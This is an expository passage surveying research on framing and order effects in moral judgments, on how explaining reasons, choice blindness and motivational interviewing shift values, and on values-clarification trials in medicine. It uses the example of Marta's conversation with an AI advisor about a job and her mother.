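Almost all the experiments described so far asked people about bets, prices, products or jobs. Moral judgments might be firmer, because people usually care more about right and wrong than about products. Psychologists have tested moral judgments for framing effects, where describing the same facts differently changes the answer, and order effects, where what people saw or answered earlier changes it. Both could have affected Marta's conversation.

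### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine that the United States is preparing for an unusual disease that experts expect to kill 600 people. One group chose between two programmes:

- Programme A saves 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

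Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. With the first programme, 400 people die. With the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Since saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die, both groups faced the same choice. Even so, 72% of people who read about lives saved chose the certain programme, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths.

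Tversky and Kahneman compared the way frames affect preferences to the way perspective affects how things look. This comparison fits the fallible discovery view, because an object keeps its shape as the viewer moves around it. But a viewer can measure the object to check its shape, and there is no similar way to check how much risk a person really wants to take with 600 lives.

### How many judgments change?

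Philosophers took up these findings because they seem to cast doubt on moral intuitions, the judgments people make without inferring them from other beliefs. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing effects make intuitions too unreliable to trust without some supporting argument. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that their reliability depends on how often a change of frame would change a person's answer.

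Demaree-Cotton illustrates her method with an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron about a man who lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. Participants rated how immoral the lie was if the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. The lie to a friend was rated worse than the lie to a stranger by 88% of those who read the stranger version first and 66% of those who read the friend version first. From this 22-point gap, Demaree-Cotton infers that the order determined the answers of about 22% of people, and that the other 78% would have answered the same way in either order.

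She did the same calculation for thirty statistically significant effects of wording, order and context. On average, 80% of people would have given the same answer under the other frame (range 60% to 96%). She left out comparisons in which researchers had found no effect, which would have raised the average.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, on descriptions that emphasise either good outcomes, such as lives saved, or bad ones, such as lives lost. In studies where each person saw only one description, the average effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.50, conventionally considered moderate. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers. For a yes-or-no question on which people divide evenly overall, a standard conversion gives about 61% saying yes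 under one description and 39% under the other.

That is a gap of about 22 points, close to Demaree-Cotton's average of 20. The two analyses find effects of similar size, although McDonald and colleagues present their results as a challenge to hers. An effect that changes about one answer in five is large enough to detect reliably in experiments, but it leaves most answers unchanged. The disagreement is mainly about whether to trust a process that goes wrong this often. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is probably good enough for a judgment a person is willing to revise, while McDonald and colleagues point out that even a lower error rate might be too high when a mistake could break up a family.

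The true average may well be smaller. McDonald and colleagues found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and an unusual cluster of published results at the threshold for statistical significance. They estimated how many studies were missing and filled them in, which added 93 hypothetical results and lowered the average to 0.22. In the yes-or-no example, this would be roughly 55% against 45%. The correction is a guess about unseen studies, so it is safer to treat 0.22 and 0.50 as the ends of a range.

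Researchers have since replicated the disease problem many times, and few doubt the direction of the effect. The average effect with the original wording is 0.55. The most famous demonstration, from 1981, found a much larger effect of about 1.2 on the same scale.

McDonald and colleagues also object that the gap between two groups is not the chance that a randomly chosen person would change their mind. If everyone who changes their answer moves in the same direction, the 22-point gap in the car experiment means that 22% of people change. But some people might judge the lie to a friend as worse only when they read the friend version first, and they would cancel out people moving the other way. With figures of 88% and 66%, anywhere from 22% to 46% of people could be changing their answer. Demaree-Cotton's 80% is therefore the highest level of stability that the data allow.

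As she acknowledges, her figure also doesn't show whether frames change everyone's judgments about a fifth of the time or change the judgments of the same fifth of people every time.

Demaree-Cotton also considers the worry that people outside the laboratory meet several frames at once. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of changing an answer, the chance that none would change it would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Marta met at least three: the question about regret, the word "loyalty", and a summary that put family first. Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on how such effects combine. The effects need not accumulate as in this calculation, because frames that push in opposite directions could cancel out.

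*Reliable but not home free?* (2016) adds that a frame can change how strongly a person holds a judgment even when it doesn't change which judgment they make. This may be the more important effect for value clarification. Marta might say in any conversation that both her mother and her work matter to her, but a moderate change in how strongly she feels about either could reverse their order.

All these estimates come from cases unlike Marta's. More than four-fifths of the comparisons that McDonald and colleagues analysed by scenario used the disease problem or a variation on it. They also excluded judgments people made about their own lives, so they counted a decision about someone else's operation as a moral judgment but not a decision about one's own. Demaree-Cotton cites research outside the moral domain that found weaker framing effects, or none, when people had strong attitudes (on abortion,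 for example) or were personally involved. We should therefore expect Marta's attachment to her mother to stay the same under almost any wording, but how she weighs it against this job may still depend on the wording.

### What an earlier question does to a later one

In 1948, the survey researchers Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether their country should let Communist reporters from abroad come in and report the news as they saw it. They also asked whether a Communist country such as Russia should let American reporters do the same. When the question about Communist reporters came first, a minority said yes. When it came second, support was about twice as high.

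Asking about American reporters first may have brought a norm of fairness to mind. Someone who has just considered what American reporters should be free to do is likely to notice that the same rule ought to apply to both sides, rather than think only about Communists. They may have believed in fair treatment all along without seeing that it applied here, in which case the answer they give after the American question is arguably the better report of their values.

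The earlier question may also have pressured people to be consistent. A respondent who had told an interviewer that Russia should admit American reporters would look like a hypocrite for saying that America shouldn't admit Russian ones. This explanation assumes much less about the person's values, since anyone who dislikes embarrassment would feel the pressure. It also applies only to people who said yes to the earlier question, whereas a reminder of fairness could influence someone who hadn't answered it.

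In other cases, an earlier question supplies a contrast, which makes the later judgment differ more from the earlier one, whereas a wish to be consistent makes them more alike. Suppose the AI system had first asked Marta how she would feel about moving away without arranging any care for her mother. Moving and paying for a daily carer would then have seemed quite responsible. If it had first asked her about a friend who gave up work to nurse a parent, the same plan might have seemed neglectful.

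Researchers can therefore sometimes infer the cause of an order effect from its direction, but they have found it hard to predict when one will occur. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, described question order as probably the least developed part of survey research, although researchers had studied it for more than forty years.

### Do philosophers resist these effects?

If people's moral judgments change because they haven't thought the issues through, professional philosophers' judgments should change less. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this partly with the trolley problem, which philosophers have debated for decades. In the Switch version, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the Push version, the only way to stop the boxcar is to push a person in front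 of it. Many people approve of the switch and object to the push.

The order in which people read the cases changed philosophers' judgments about as much as it changed those of other academics and of people outside universities. It also seemed to influence whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect. Of the philosophers who first read about harms as side effects, 62% endorsed a version of this principle, compared with 46% of those who first read about harms as means. This result is more troubling than the others because endorsing a principle is much closer to stating a value than judging a single case is.

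In a larger 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether expertise and reflection would remove the effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This half spent about twice as long on the trolley cases as the rest.

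It made no detectable difference to the framing and order effects. On problems modelled on the disease problem, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme when the description was about deaths and 32% when it was about lives saved. That 47-point gap is nearly as large as the one in 1981. The gap for other academics was 40 points. Philosophers who said they had expertise on these issues were no more consistent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman write that their results surprised them and that they are still inclined to think enough expertise would help. Their groups of specialists were fairly small, and a short delay is a weak test of reflection. But philosophers who said they had a stable opinion on the issues before the experiment were no more consistent either, which is a reason for caution about Marta's feeling that the summary was exactly right.

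The 2015 study did not replicate the earlier finding about principles. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect at nearly the same rate whether they read Switch first (59%) or the other case first (62%). A different manipulation did influence them. Some participants read a version of Push in which a lever drops the person through a trapdoor, and 32% of the philosophers in this group later said it is morally better to do harm in a personal, face-to-face way than in a less personal way, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. The evidence that examples change people's general principles is mixed, and considerably weaker than the evidence that they change verdicts on cases.

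Question order also affected some verdicts much more than others. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating for Push was 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. The average for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, crossing the neutral point of 4. People who had read about Push first apparently tried to judge Switch in the same way. A contrast with Push should have made Switch look better instead of worse.

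### What a change of answer can mean

A person may answer two versions of a question differently because they have two real values that conflict and each version brings a different one to mind, or because they understood the versions differently. Both explanations need to be ruled out before concluding that the person had no value to report.

The easiest explanation to test is that people misunderstand the numbers. David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as meaning at least 200, and "400 people will die" as meaning at least 400. If they do, it makes sense to prefer the certain programme when the wording is about lives saved and the gamble when it is about deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that people should then respond to each wording the same way whenever they see it. But people's choices moved closer to an even split when they had first seen a similar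 problem with the opposite wording. Philosophers familiar with the disease problem should also have known that the numbers were exact, but the framing effect was no smaller among them.

Misunderstanding does explain some other cases. In *Numbers do not add up!*, Macchi and Zulato (2021) argue that a well-known framing effect in medical decisions came from a misleading way of presenting the death figures. In another experiment, *Wording effects in moral judgments*, online participants judged fifteen moral scenarios and were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These answers are consistent, because a person can think an act wrong without thinking that anyone should forbid it. Similarly, if one AI system asked Marta about "loyalty" and another asked about "duty", she might rank loyalty above her career and duty below it without contradicting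 herself.

The best evidence for competing values comes from *Moral preference reversals*, a set of six studies with 719 participants. When people rated cases separately, they judged it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. When they saw the cases together, they reversed their ranking. A plausible explanation is that the number of people saved means little without another number to compare it with, while a direct killing is shocking on its own. Most people care about both the manner of a killing and the number of lives at stake, and the question format seems to have changed how much weight they gave to each.

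A shift in a predictable direction does not by itself show that people have competing values, since the experiments with social security digits showed that an arbitrary number also moves prices in a predictable direction. A better test is whether the person would accept what moved them as a reason. Someone who learns that two random digits influenced their price will want to disregard the digits, whereas someone who rated a case more favourably after noticing that it saves more lives will probably call that a good reason.

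The disease problem is harder to classify. Few people would defend the choice between "saved" and "die" as a reason to prefer one programme, which suggests a mere bias. But describing lives saved draws attention to the 200 people whom the gamble might not save, while describing deaths draws attention to the 400 who are certain to die under the other programme. Both are serious moral concerns, and someone who feels both but has never had to rank them could easily give different answers under the two wordings without misunderstanding anything.

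### When people see both versions

The three explanations make different predictions about people who see both versions. If people misread one version, clearer wording should bring their answers together. If they have competing values, they may hesitate or remain torn, but the order of the versions should matter little once they have both concerns in view. If there was no value behind their answers, they should tend to follow whichever version they saw first, or answer differently a week later.

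Researchers long assumed that people who noticed the connection between two versions would correct themselves. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago, in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, describe how experimenters have tried to prevent this by inserting filler questions or a delay. Some studies in which people answer both versions still find effects. In the 19 such articles that McDonald and colleagues reviewed, the average effect was 0.67. This figure isn't comparable to the 0.50 for separate groups, because it measures the average change against how much individual changes vary. It does show that many people answer the two versions differently and let the difference stand, at least when the researchers don't point it out.

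Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing separate groups cannot show how many individuals change their judgment. They tested four kinds of moral framing effect by giving the same people both versions of the cases, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. The studies on killing directly and indirectly also found reversals when the same people rated the cases both separately and together.

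Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants answered two disease-type problems with opposite wordings, one after the other. Many seem to have carried something over from their first answer to their second, as one would expect from people without a settled view. The order of the problems affected their choices, which would not have happened if they had recognised a single correct answer. Nor did they judge each problem afresh, since their choices on the second problem differed from those of people who saw the same wording first.

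People may judge the same case differently on two occasions even when the wording is identical. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) note in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that researchers have paid relatively little attention to how stable moral judgments are over time. Without a group that sees the same version twice, researchers can easily mistake ordinary fluctuation for a framing effect.

Each of the three explanations probably accounts for some of the evidence. People can have a firm view that it is wrong to push someone in front of a train but hardly any view about switching the track, so in a single experiment their answers to the first question will be stable while their answers to the second drift. Misunderstanding explains some effects of wording, but does not easily explain the results of the disease problem. Competing values seem the most likely explanation where each version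 of a question emphasises something that people would defend as important.

Marta could also compare two versions of her question, the one about regret and one about what she hoped for when she applied. If they led her to different rankings and she still felt torn after seeing both answers, an accurate summary would say that she cares deeply about both and has not yet ranked them.

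## Does thinking and talking about values change them?

Besides answering questions, Marta wrote several sentences about her mother, accepted a word for what she felt, and agreed to a summary of her priorities. Those who help others clarify their values usually hope that this kind of talk clarifies commitments people already have. Psychologists have tested its effects in experiments without AI by asking people to write down reasons for their values, to explain a preference before choosing, and to confirm a record of their earlier answers.

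### Values without arguments

In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire studied cultural truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone in a society shares and hardly anyone questions. One was that people should brush their teeth every day. People agreed strongly with these beliefs but could say little to defend them, and a paragraph or two of counter-arguments often changed their minds. Gregory Maio, who studies the psychology of values, wondered whether values such as equality and helpfulness were similar. In a podcast interview, Opinion Science's *Values with Greg Maio*, he recalls noticing that people often base an argument on a value but can rarely say why the value matters.

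Someone who already has arguments for a value should not be much affected by writing them down. Someone who has never needed any must come up with them on the spot, and may then adjust their view of the value to fit them. Maio and Olson (1998) tested this idea with students in *Values as truisms*. In the first of three experiments, 77 students rated values concerned with other people's welfare. Some then analysed their reasons for finding these values important or unimportant, while others explained why they liked or disliked various drinks. Analysing reasons changed the value ratings.

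In the second experiment, analysing reasons did not change students' ratings when Maio and Olson gave them supporting arguments beforehand. This suggests that the ratings changed in the first experiment because the students had no arguments ready. In the third experiment, analysing reasons changed the ratings of people with a range of personalities. The new ratings predicted students' related attitudes less well than the old ones did, but only among high self-monitors, people who adjust how they present themselves to suit the company. Reflection apparently made their reports of their values less accurate, perhaps because they wrote down reasons that would sound good to others.

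Maio and Olson describe the shift only as a change. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), a review of such experiments, describes it as an increase in importance. The hypothesis allows a shift in either direction, since a person who can think of only weak reasons for a value might well decide that it matters less.

A person can hold a value without having reasons for it. *The Use of Social Values* (Frost, 2006) explains that, on Maio and Olson's account, the importance of a value comes from strong feelings and from memories of having acted on it. Adults teach children honesty as an absolute, without giving them the arguments for and against it, so most people never put those arguments together. Marta's attachment to her mother probably rests on decades of visits and phone calls. If someone asked her why loyalty matters, she would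 have to come up with an argument for a value that had never depended on one.

Values with so little argument behind them should be easy to attack. Maio recalls writing a couple of pages against equality and expecting people to resist, but their ratings moved by something like 30% of the scale, though he says he cannot remember the exact figure. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, then tested whether people could prepare for such an attack. Some students wrote arguments for equality, some worked through arguments against it, and others did neither. All then read an essay attacking equality. Both groups that had worked with arguments were less persuaded than the control group (*d* = 0.57, a moderate effect). In a second experiment, just reading a list of twenty reasons also gave some protection.

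Reflection can therefore unsettle a value and also make it harder to change later. The two results are compatible if the reasons a person comes up with become part of what supports the value. It would then matter a good deal which reasons came to mind when the person first reflected on it.

An experiment by Kevin Blankenship and colleagues suggests that values are no firmer than opinions about particular policies. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) report in *Attitudes and Values* that a message attacking equality changed people's views on affirmative action more than a message attacking affirmative action directly. People may be on guard when someone disputes a policy they support, but few have practice defending equality itself.

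These experiments can be consistent with the evidence that people's values stay much the same for years, because a belief that nobody challenges will be stable even if it could not survive a challenge. In everyday life Marta rarely meets anyone who argues against caring for one's mother or asks her to justify it. Long-term studies measure values under those ordinary conditions, whereas a conversation about values is unusual.

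### How reasons affect behaviour

Writing reasons can also affect what people do, even if it doesn't change their ratings of a value. In one experiment in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (Maio, Olson and colleagues, 2001), some participants listed reasons for valuing equality and rated its importance, while others only rated it, which brought the value to mind without asking for reasons. Then, in what seemed to be a separate study, participants divided points between their own team and another. Those who had listed reasons divided the points more equally, although they had substantial incentives to favour their own side.

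The reasons did not work by making equality more important to people. The researchers thought writing reasons had brought concrete examples to mind, and participants who mentioned examples, such as affirmative action at work, did behave more equally than those who did not. Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009), in *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally*, tested this explanation by varying the example. In the first two experiments, some participants thought about equality in relation to workplace discrimination against women, and others in relation to discrimination against left-handed people. Nearly everyone in a separate group of students thought both kinds unacceptable, but the first is a far more typical case of inequality. The third experiment used different examples, and across all four experiments, people who had thought about a typical case went on to divide points more equally than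 those who had thought about an unusual one.

None of the examples had anything to do with the two teams, so the experiments show that an example can influence whether people see a value as relevant to the next situation. Marta's sentences about her mother gave her a typical example of loyalty. If the effect extends to her case, she would be more likely afterwards to see the job offer as a test of loyalty. An observer who only compared her ratings of loyalty's importance before and after the conversation could miss this change.

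### Twenty-five attempts to change values

Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments, from 14 articles published between 1998 and 2019, that tried to change how important people consider particular values. The reported effects were mostly small to medium. The reviewers describe the changes as voluntary, although participants usually learned the study's purpose only in the debriefing.

One of these experiments shows how a procedure can make a value less important to people without mentioning it. Maio and three colleagues had students rank their values, then showed them a made-up ranking by their peers that put one group of values first. The students read a short essay about those values and wrote down why their peers might consider them important. Those values became more important to the students, and the values opposite them on Schwartz's circle became less important. In Marta's conversation,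 the reply about loyalty might similarly have made achievement seem less important to her, though nobody argued against it.

Other experiments changed ratings without any discussion of values. Mario Mikulincer and colleagues asked people to remember a distressing event when they had asked a parent or another adult for help and received it. These people then rated benevolence and universalism as more important than other participants did. In another study, students who usually put their own success first gave more weight to other people's welfare if they had thought about their own death rather than a toothache. The question about regret led Marta to think about her mother's last years, so her memories may have made benevolence more important to her before the system mentioned loyalty.

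*Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014) is the best-known attempt to produce a lasting change in values. It reports three experiments involving 142 undergraduates. In a 30-minute exercise, students read scientific evidence that caring for others has benefits and that people are more benevolent than most of us realise. They ticked off kind acts they had done from a checklist of common ones, wrote about a time they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that benevolence matters. A control group did similar exercises about personality.

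Arieli and colleagues had students make the case for benevolence in their own words and from their own memories. The exercise raised the importance students gave to caring values (*d* = 0.53) and made them more likely to help (*d* = 0.64). In an experiment with 58 students, the difference in values was still there four weeks later (*d* = 0.43), but this estimate is imprecise. If it compares two groups of 29, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.95. In the job-choice experiments of Simon and colleagues, by contrast, most of the inflated ratings had faded within a week. The change in values may have lasted longer partly because the students produced the arguments themselves.

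The experiment most like value clarification is probably one by the Japanese researcher Hirose. Participants rated their values, imagined how they would feel if they achieved each one, and rated how much pleasure it would give them, without anyone arguing for a particular value. Afterwards they rated their values as more important, but three months later the increase remained for only three: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suggest that the increases in the last two may have lasted because Japanese politics at the time reinforced those values.

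This fits a model by Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin, in which values can change automatically or through conscious effort. A cue such as a song can make a value more prominent for a while, but the effect fades unless the cue recurs or the person consciously reconsiders their priorities. On this model, one evening's conversation would matter mainly if Marta kept thinking about it or arranged her life around its conclusion.

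These effects may be smaller than the studies report. Russo and colleagues note that journals often do not publish unsuccessful experiments, and the pattern of results suggests that some are missing. They estimate that Arieli and colleagues' first experiment had a 69% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. If all 25 experiments had the same chance and every effect were real, about eight should have failed, but the review found significant changes in almost all of them. Most participants were undergraduates in laboratories, and only a couple of studies checked whether the change lasted.

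The experiments also mostly pushed in one direction, with more than half trying to raise only concern for other people's welfare, which most people already consider important and others approve of. They therefore provide less evidence about whether an advisor could make someone care less about their family. Because such tasks steer people towards particular values, as Rahman and colleagues point out, only the later chatbot experiments test conversations meant to be non-directive.

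### When explaining a preference spoils it

If reflection helps people see more clearly the preferences they already have, people who reflect more should make choices that suit them better. The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues spent years testing this prediction. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked for a consumer magazine. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (a correlation of .55). Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with the experts (.11).

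Expert opinion is a questionable standard, because a person can reasonably like a jam that experts dislike. Wilson, Douglas Lisle and colleagues avoided this problem in *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993). Students evaluated five posters, some reproductions of famous paintings and the rest humorous, and chose one to take home. Half of them first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Nearly all the others chose a reproduction, but about a third of those who had analysed their reasons chose a humorous poster. Three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choice.

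Wilson and colleagues think people often cannot observe what makes them like a picture. When asked for reasons, people mention features that sound plausible and are easy to put into words, whether or not those features caused the liking. For example, it may be easier to say what is funny about a poster than what is appealing about a painting of water lilies. People then adjust their attitude to match the reasons they gave, and choose a poster on that basis. Over the following weeks their original feeling returns, and they would then prefer a different poster.

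This finding is evidence against the idea that more reflection makes people more accurate about their preferences. It does not support the construction view, though people sometimes cite it that way. If the students had no preference before they wrote their reasons, it is hard to see why the reasons would lead them to a worse choice or what feeling could return afterwards. The finding fits fallible discovery better, provided we add that careful analysis can itself cause errors.

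The study was small, and a poster affects a person's life much less than a career does. Wilson, Dolores Kraft and Dana Dunn's *The Disruptive Effects of Explaining Attitudes* (1989) also found that giving reasons changed attitudes mainly among people who knew little about the subject. People who have thought about something for years can presumably give reasons closer to their real ones.

The effect also depends on the kind of judgment. John McMackin and Slovic repeated the comparison in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (2000), using one intuitive task and one analytical task. Giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. So reflection helps when people can state and work through the considerations that matter.

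Some parts of Marta's decision are easier to put into words than others. She can state the salary, the distance and the cost of a carer, and she would probably do better to write them down than to rely on a vague impression. It is much harder to describe what seeing her mother twice a month would be like. An exercise that asks for reasons on both sides may give too much weight to whatever she can explain easily. For some people this would favour the job, since the arguments for a career are familiar. In Marta's conversation it may have favoured staying, because loyalty is a more respectable reason than fear of change, which she may also have felt.

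Relationships are a closer comparison to values than posters are. *Why Do I Love Thee?* (Wilson and Kraft, 1993) asked students in relationships to analyse once a week why the relationship was going as it was. Their feelings about the relationship shifted to match the reasons they happened to write down. Someone whose first reasons are encouraging may become more attached, while someone whose first reasons are complaints may become less attached. The change alone doesn't show which of them has learned something true about the relationship.

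### Defending answers one never gave

In the experiments on reasons, people explained their own opinions. Lars Hall and Petter Johansson, cognitive scientists at Lund University in Sweden, developed a method to test whether people notice when they are asked to explain an opinion that isn't theirs. In their first study, people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other one. People detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and some praised a feature, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen did not have. The researchers call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness."

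Moral opinions might be harder to change than a slight preference between two strangers' faces. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012) by giving 160 passers-by a questionnaire on a clipboard that asked how far they agreed with moral principles or with positions on current controversies. As they turned the pages, a hidden slip of paper came away and reversed the meaning of two statements, so a person who had agreed that something was permissible now seemed to have agreed that it was forbidden. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers.

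Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversed positions, and many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. Some people may have misread the statement or been too polite to object, but neither explains well why someone would argue fluently for the reversed view.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg et al., 2018) tested whether people's political views change after they are shown false versions of their own answers. In the first of two experiments, 140 people gave their opinions on political issues, and the researchers secretly changed some of their answers to the opposite position. One group only confirmed the altered answers, while another also explained them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again later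 in the session and a week afterwards, both groups' views had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had explained them. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. People with stronger analytical skills corrected more of the alterations, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

People can argue sincerely for a position they have just rejected, probably in part because values are abstract. Most people care about both security and freedom, so they can find a genuine reason for either side of an argument about surveillance. Frost describes related research on values as justifications, in which people who disagree about an issue such as abortion cite different values as relevant to it, beyond any difference in how important they consider those values. Participants who defended a reversed answer may therefore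 have expressed a value they really held but been wrong about the conclusion they had drawn from it.

Like the altered questionnaire, the advisor's summary came to Marta as a record of what she had said, and people tend to trust such records. The participants had more reason to be suspicious than she did, because the altered answer was the opposite of what they had marked. Marta's summary included two things she had really mentioned and added only a ranking. People would probably notice an added ranking less often than a reversed answer, though these experiments did not test this.

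The 2018 study also suggests that people are more likely to keep believing a mistaken summary if they are asked to justify it. If the system had next asked Marta why loyalty comes first for her, she would have had to argue for a ranking she had never made, which might have done more to strengthen that view than to test it. It would be safer to ask her to write her own ranking before showing her any summary, or to show her two summaries that order the values differently and have her argue against each. The answers that participants corrected are better evidence of what they already thought, as Marta's rejection of the summary would have been.

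### Counselling that draws out the client's reasons

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that deliberately uses people's own arguments to persuade them. The psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983, for people with drinking problems, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. It starts from the observation that people who are torn about changing a habit already have arguments on both sides. If the counsellor argues for change, the client tends to argue against it and may become more convinced that way. The counsellor therefore tries to get the client to argue for change, which practitioners call change talk.

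Counsellors do this mainly through open questions, reflections and summaries. In a reflection, the counsellor states a guess at what the client means. If a client said "I can't just leave her", a counsellor might well answer that loyalty sounds important to the client, as the AI system did with Marta, and then let the client correct the guess if it is wrong. Miller and Rollnick compare one kind of summary to a bouquet, because the counsellor collects the client's own statements in favour of change and hands them back together. Some counsellors also ask clients to sort cards printed with values by importance, and then discuss with them how their drinking fits with the values they put first.

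Advocates of the method say that it evokes motivation the client already has rather than installing it. Lisa Hagen Glynn and Theresa Moyers (2010) tested part of this process in *Chasing Change Talk*. Counsellors met students who had concerns about their drinking and alternated between two approaches within each session. In some segments they tried to elicit and reinforce change talk. In others they carried out a functional analysis, a more neutral examination of what leads the person to drink and what follows from it. Clients produced more change talk in the segments where the counsellor tried to elicit it.

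Because the counsellors alternated within a session, differences between clients cannot explain the result. The clients made every argument themselves, but the counsellor influenced how many of those arguments favoured change. We would expect this if people hold many considerations of their own at once and a conversation brings out some more than others.

It is less certain whether the additional change talk leads to change. Molly Magill and colleagues (2014) combined studies of such sessions in *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing*. Counsellors who used the recommended techniques heard more talk in favour of change, but no less talk against it. Clients who spoke more against change did worse afterwards, while change talk by itself did not predict improvement. Counsellors can apparently get people to say more in favour of change without removing the reservations that predict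 what they do later, so an advisor who wants to know where a person stands should pay particular attention to objections that persist.

Motivational interviewing openly steers the client towards a particular change. It suits cases in which the client wants help with drinking and the counsellor has good grounds for thinking that drinking less would be better. Nobody has similar grounds for telling Marta to stay in her job or leave. For choices like hers, Miller and Gary Rose recommend in *Motivational Interviewing and Decisional Balance* (2015) that the counsellor explore the advantages and disadvantages of each option equally thoroughly, without favouring either. However, they concluded from earlier studies that this exercise tends to reduce commitment to change in people who are still undecided. If the same is true of decisions about jobs, a balanced conversation would make Marta somewhat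 more likely to stay.

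## Does values clarification help patients choose?

Medical researchers have tested value clarification in randomised trials for decades, giving an exercise to some patients and not to others.

Many medical decisions have no option that is best for everyone. Whether a man should have a prostate cancer test depends partly on how he weighs a small chance of avoiding death from cancer against the chance of unnecessary treatment. Clinics therefore offer decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that describe the options and help patients consider what matters to them.

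Researchers in this field use "values" more loosely than Schwartz does. In the systematic review *Clarifying Values*, Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) apply the word to anything that matters to a person about a health decision, from religious beliefs to feelings about a side effect. Most of the exercises concern features of treatments, so patients usually state something closer to a preference than to a value such as loyalty.

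### The exercises

In the simplest exercises, patients move a slider to show how much each feature matters, or rank the features. In others, they list the advantages and disadvantages of an option and mark how much each one counts. Some decision aids show the result as a balance scale tipping to one side.

Trade-off tasks make people give something up. In some, patients choose repeatedly between invented treatments that differ in several ways, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. In a time trade-off, patients say how much of their remaining life they would give up to avoid living with a condition. Someone who would give up two of twenty years values life with the condition at 0.9, where 1 is full health. With patient stories, people follow several characters through the same decision and pick the one they identify with. Some clinicians use no set task and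 just talk with the patient about what matters.

Researchers have most often tested a design called multicriteria decision analysis, in which the patient rates how much each feature matters and a program calculates which option fits the ratings best. Suppose a man with knee arthritis is choosing between a knee replacement and continued medication with physiotherapy. He rates three features from 0 to 10. For each option, the program multiplies each rating by a score for how well the option does on that feature, then adds up the results.

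| Feature | His rating | Score for the operation | Score for medication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less pain | 9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Avoiding the risks of surgery | 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| A short recovery | 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Total (rating × score) | | 9.5 | 9.9 |

Medication scores slightly higher. If he had rated a short recovery 2 instead of 3, the operation would have scored higher, 9.3 to 9.0. A man who has never had an operation could easily give either rating. He also rated only the features that the designers included. If his main worry is that his wife would have to look after him for weeks, the program may not include it. Witteman and colleagues also mention this limitation.

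### What the trials found

Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues (2013) reviewed 13 trials comparing decision support with and without values clarification exercises and found mixed results. Witteman and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 articles describing trials of 43 exercises. Participants faced a real decision in 22 of the 43 and a hypothetical one in most of the others.

The main outcome was whether people's choices matched the values they had stated. Across 11 trials, the exercises reduced the share of mismatched choices by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6), or about one fewer mismatch for every 25 people who did an exercise. In 14 trials, the exercises also reduced decisional conflict, a questionnaire measure of how uncertain, uninformed and unsupported people feel about a decision. The reduction was a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small.

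Choices matched people's values more often with decision analysis than with the other designs. Neither forcing people to consider trade-offs nor basing the exercise on a formal theory made a significant difference. Open discussion, the design most like Marta's conversation, did not do especially well. In one trial of 99 people with advanced cancer, discussion improved communication with doctors but increased distress.

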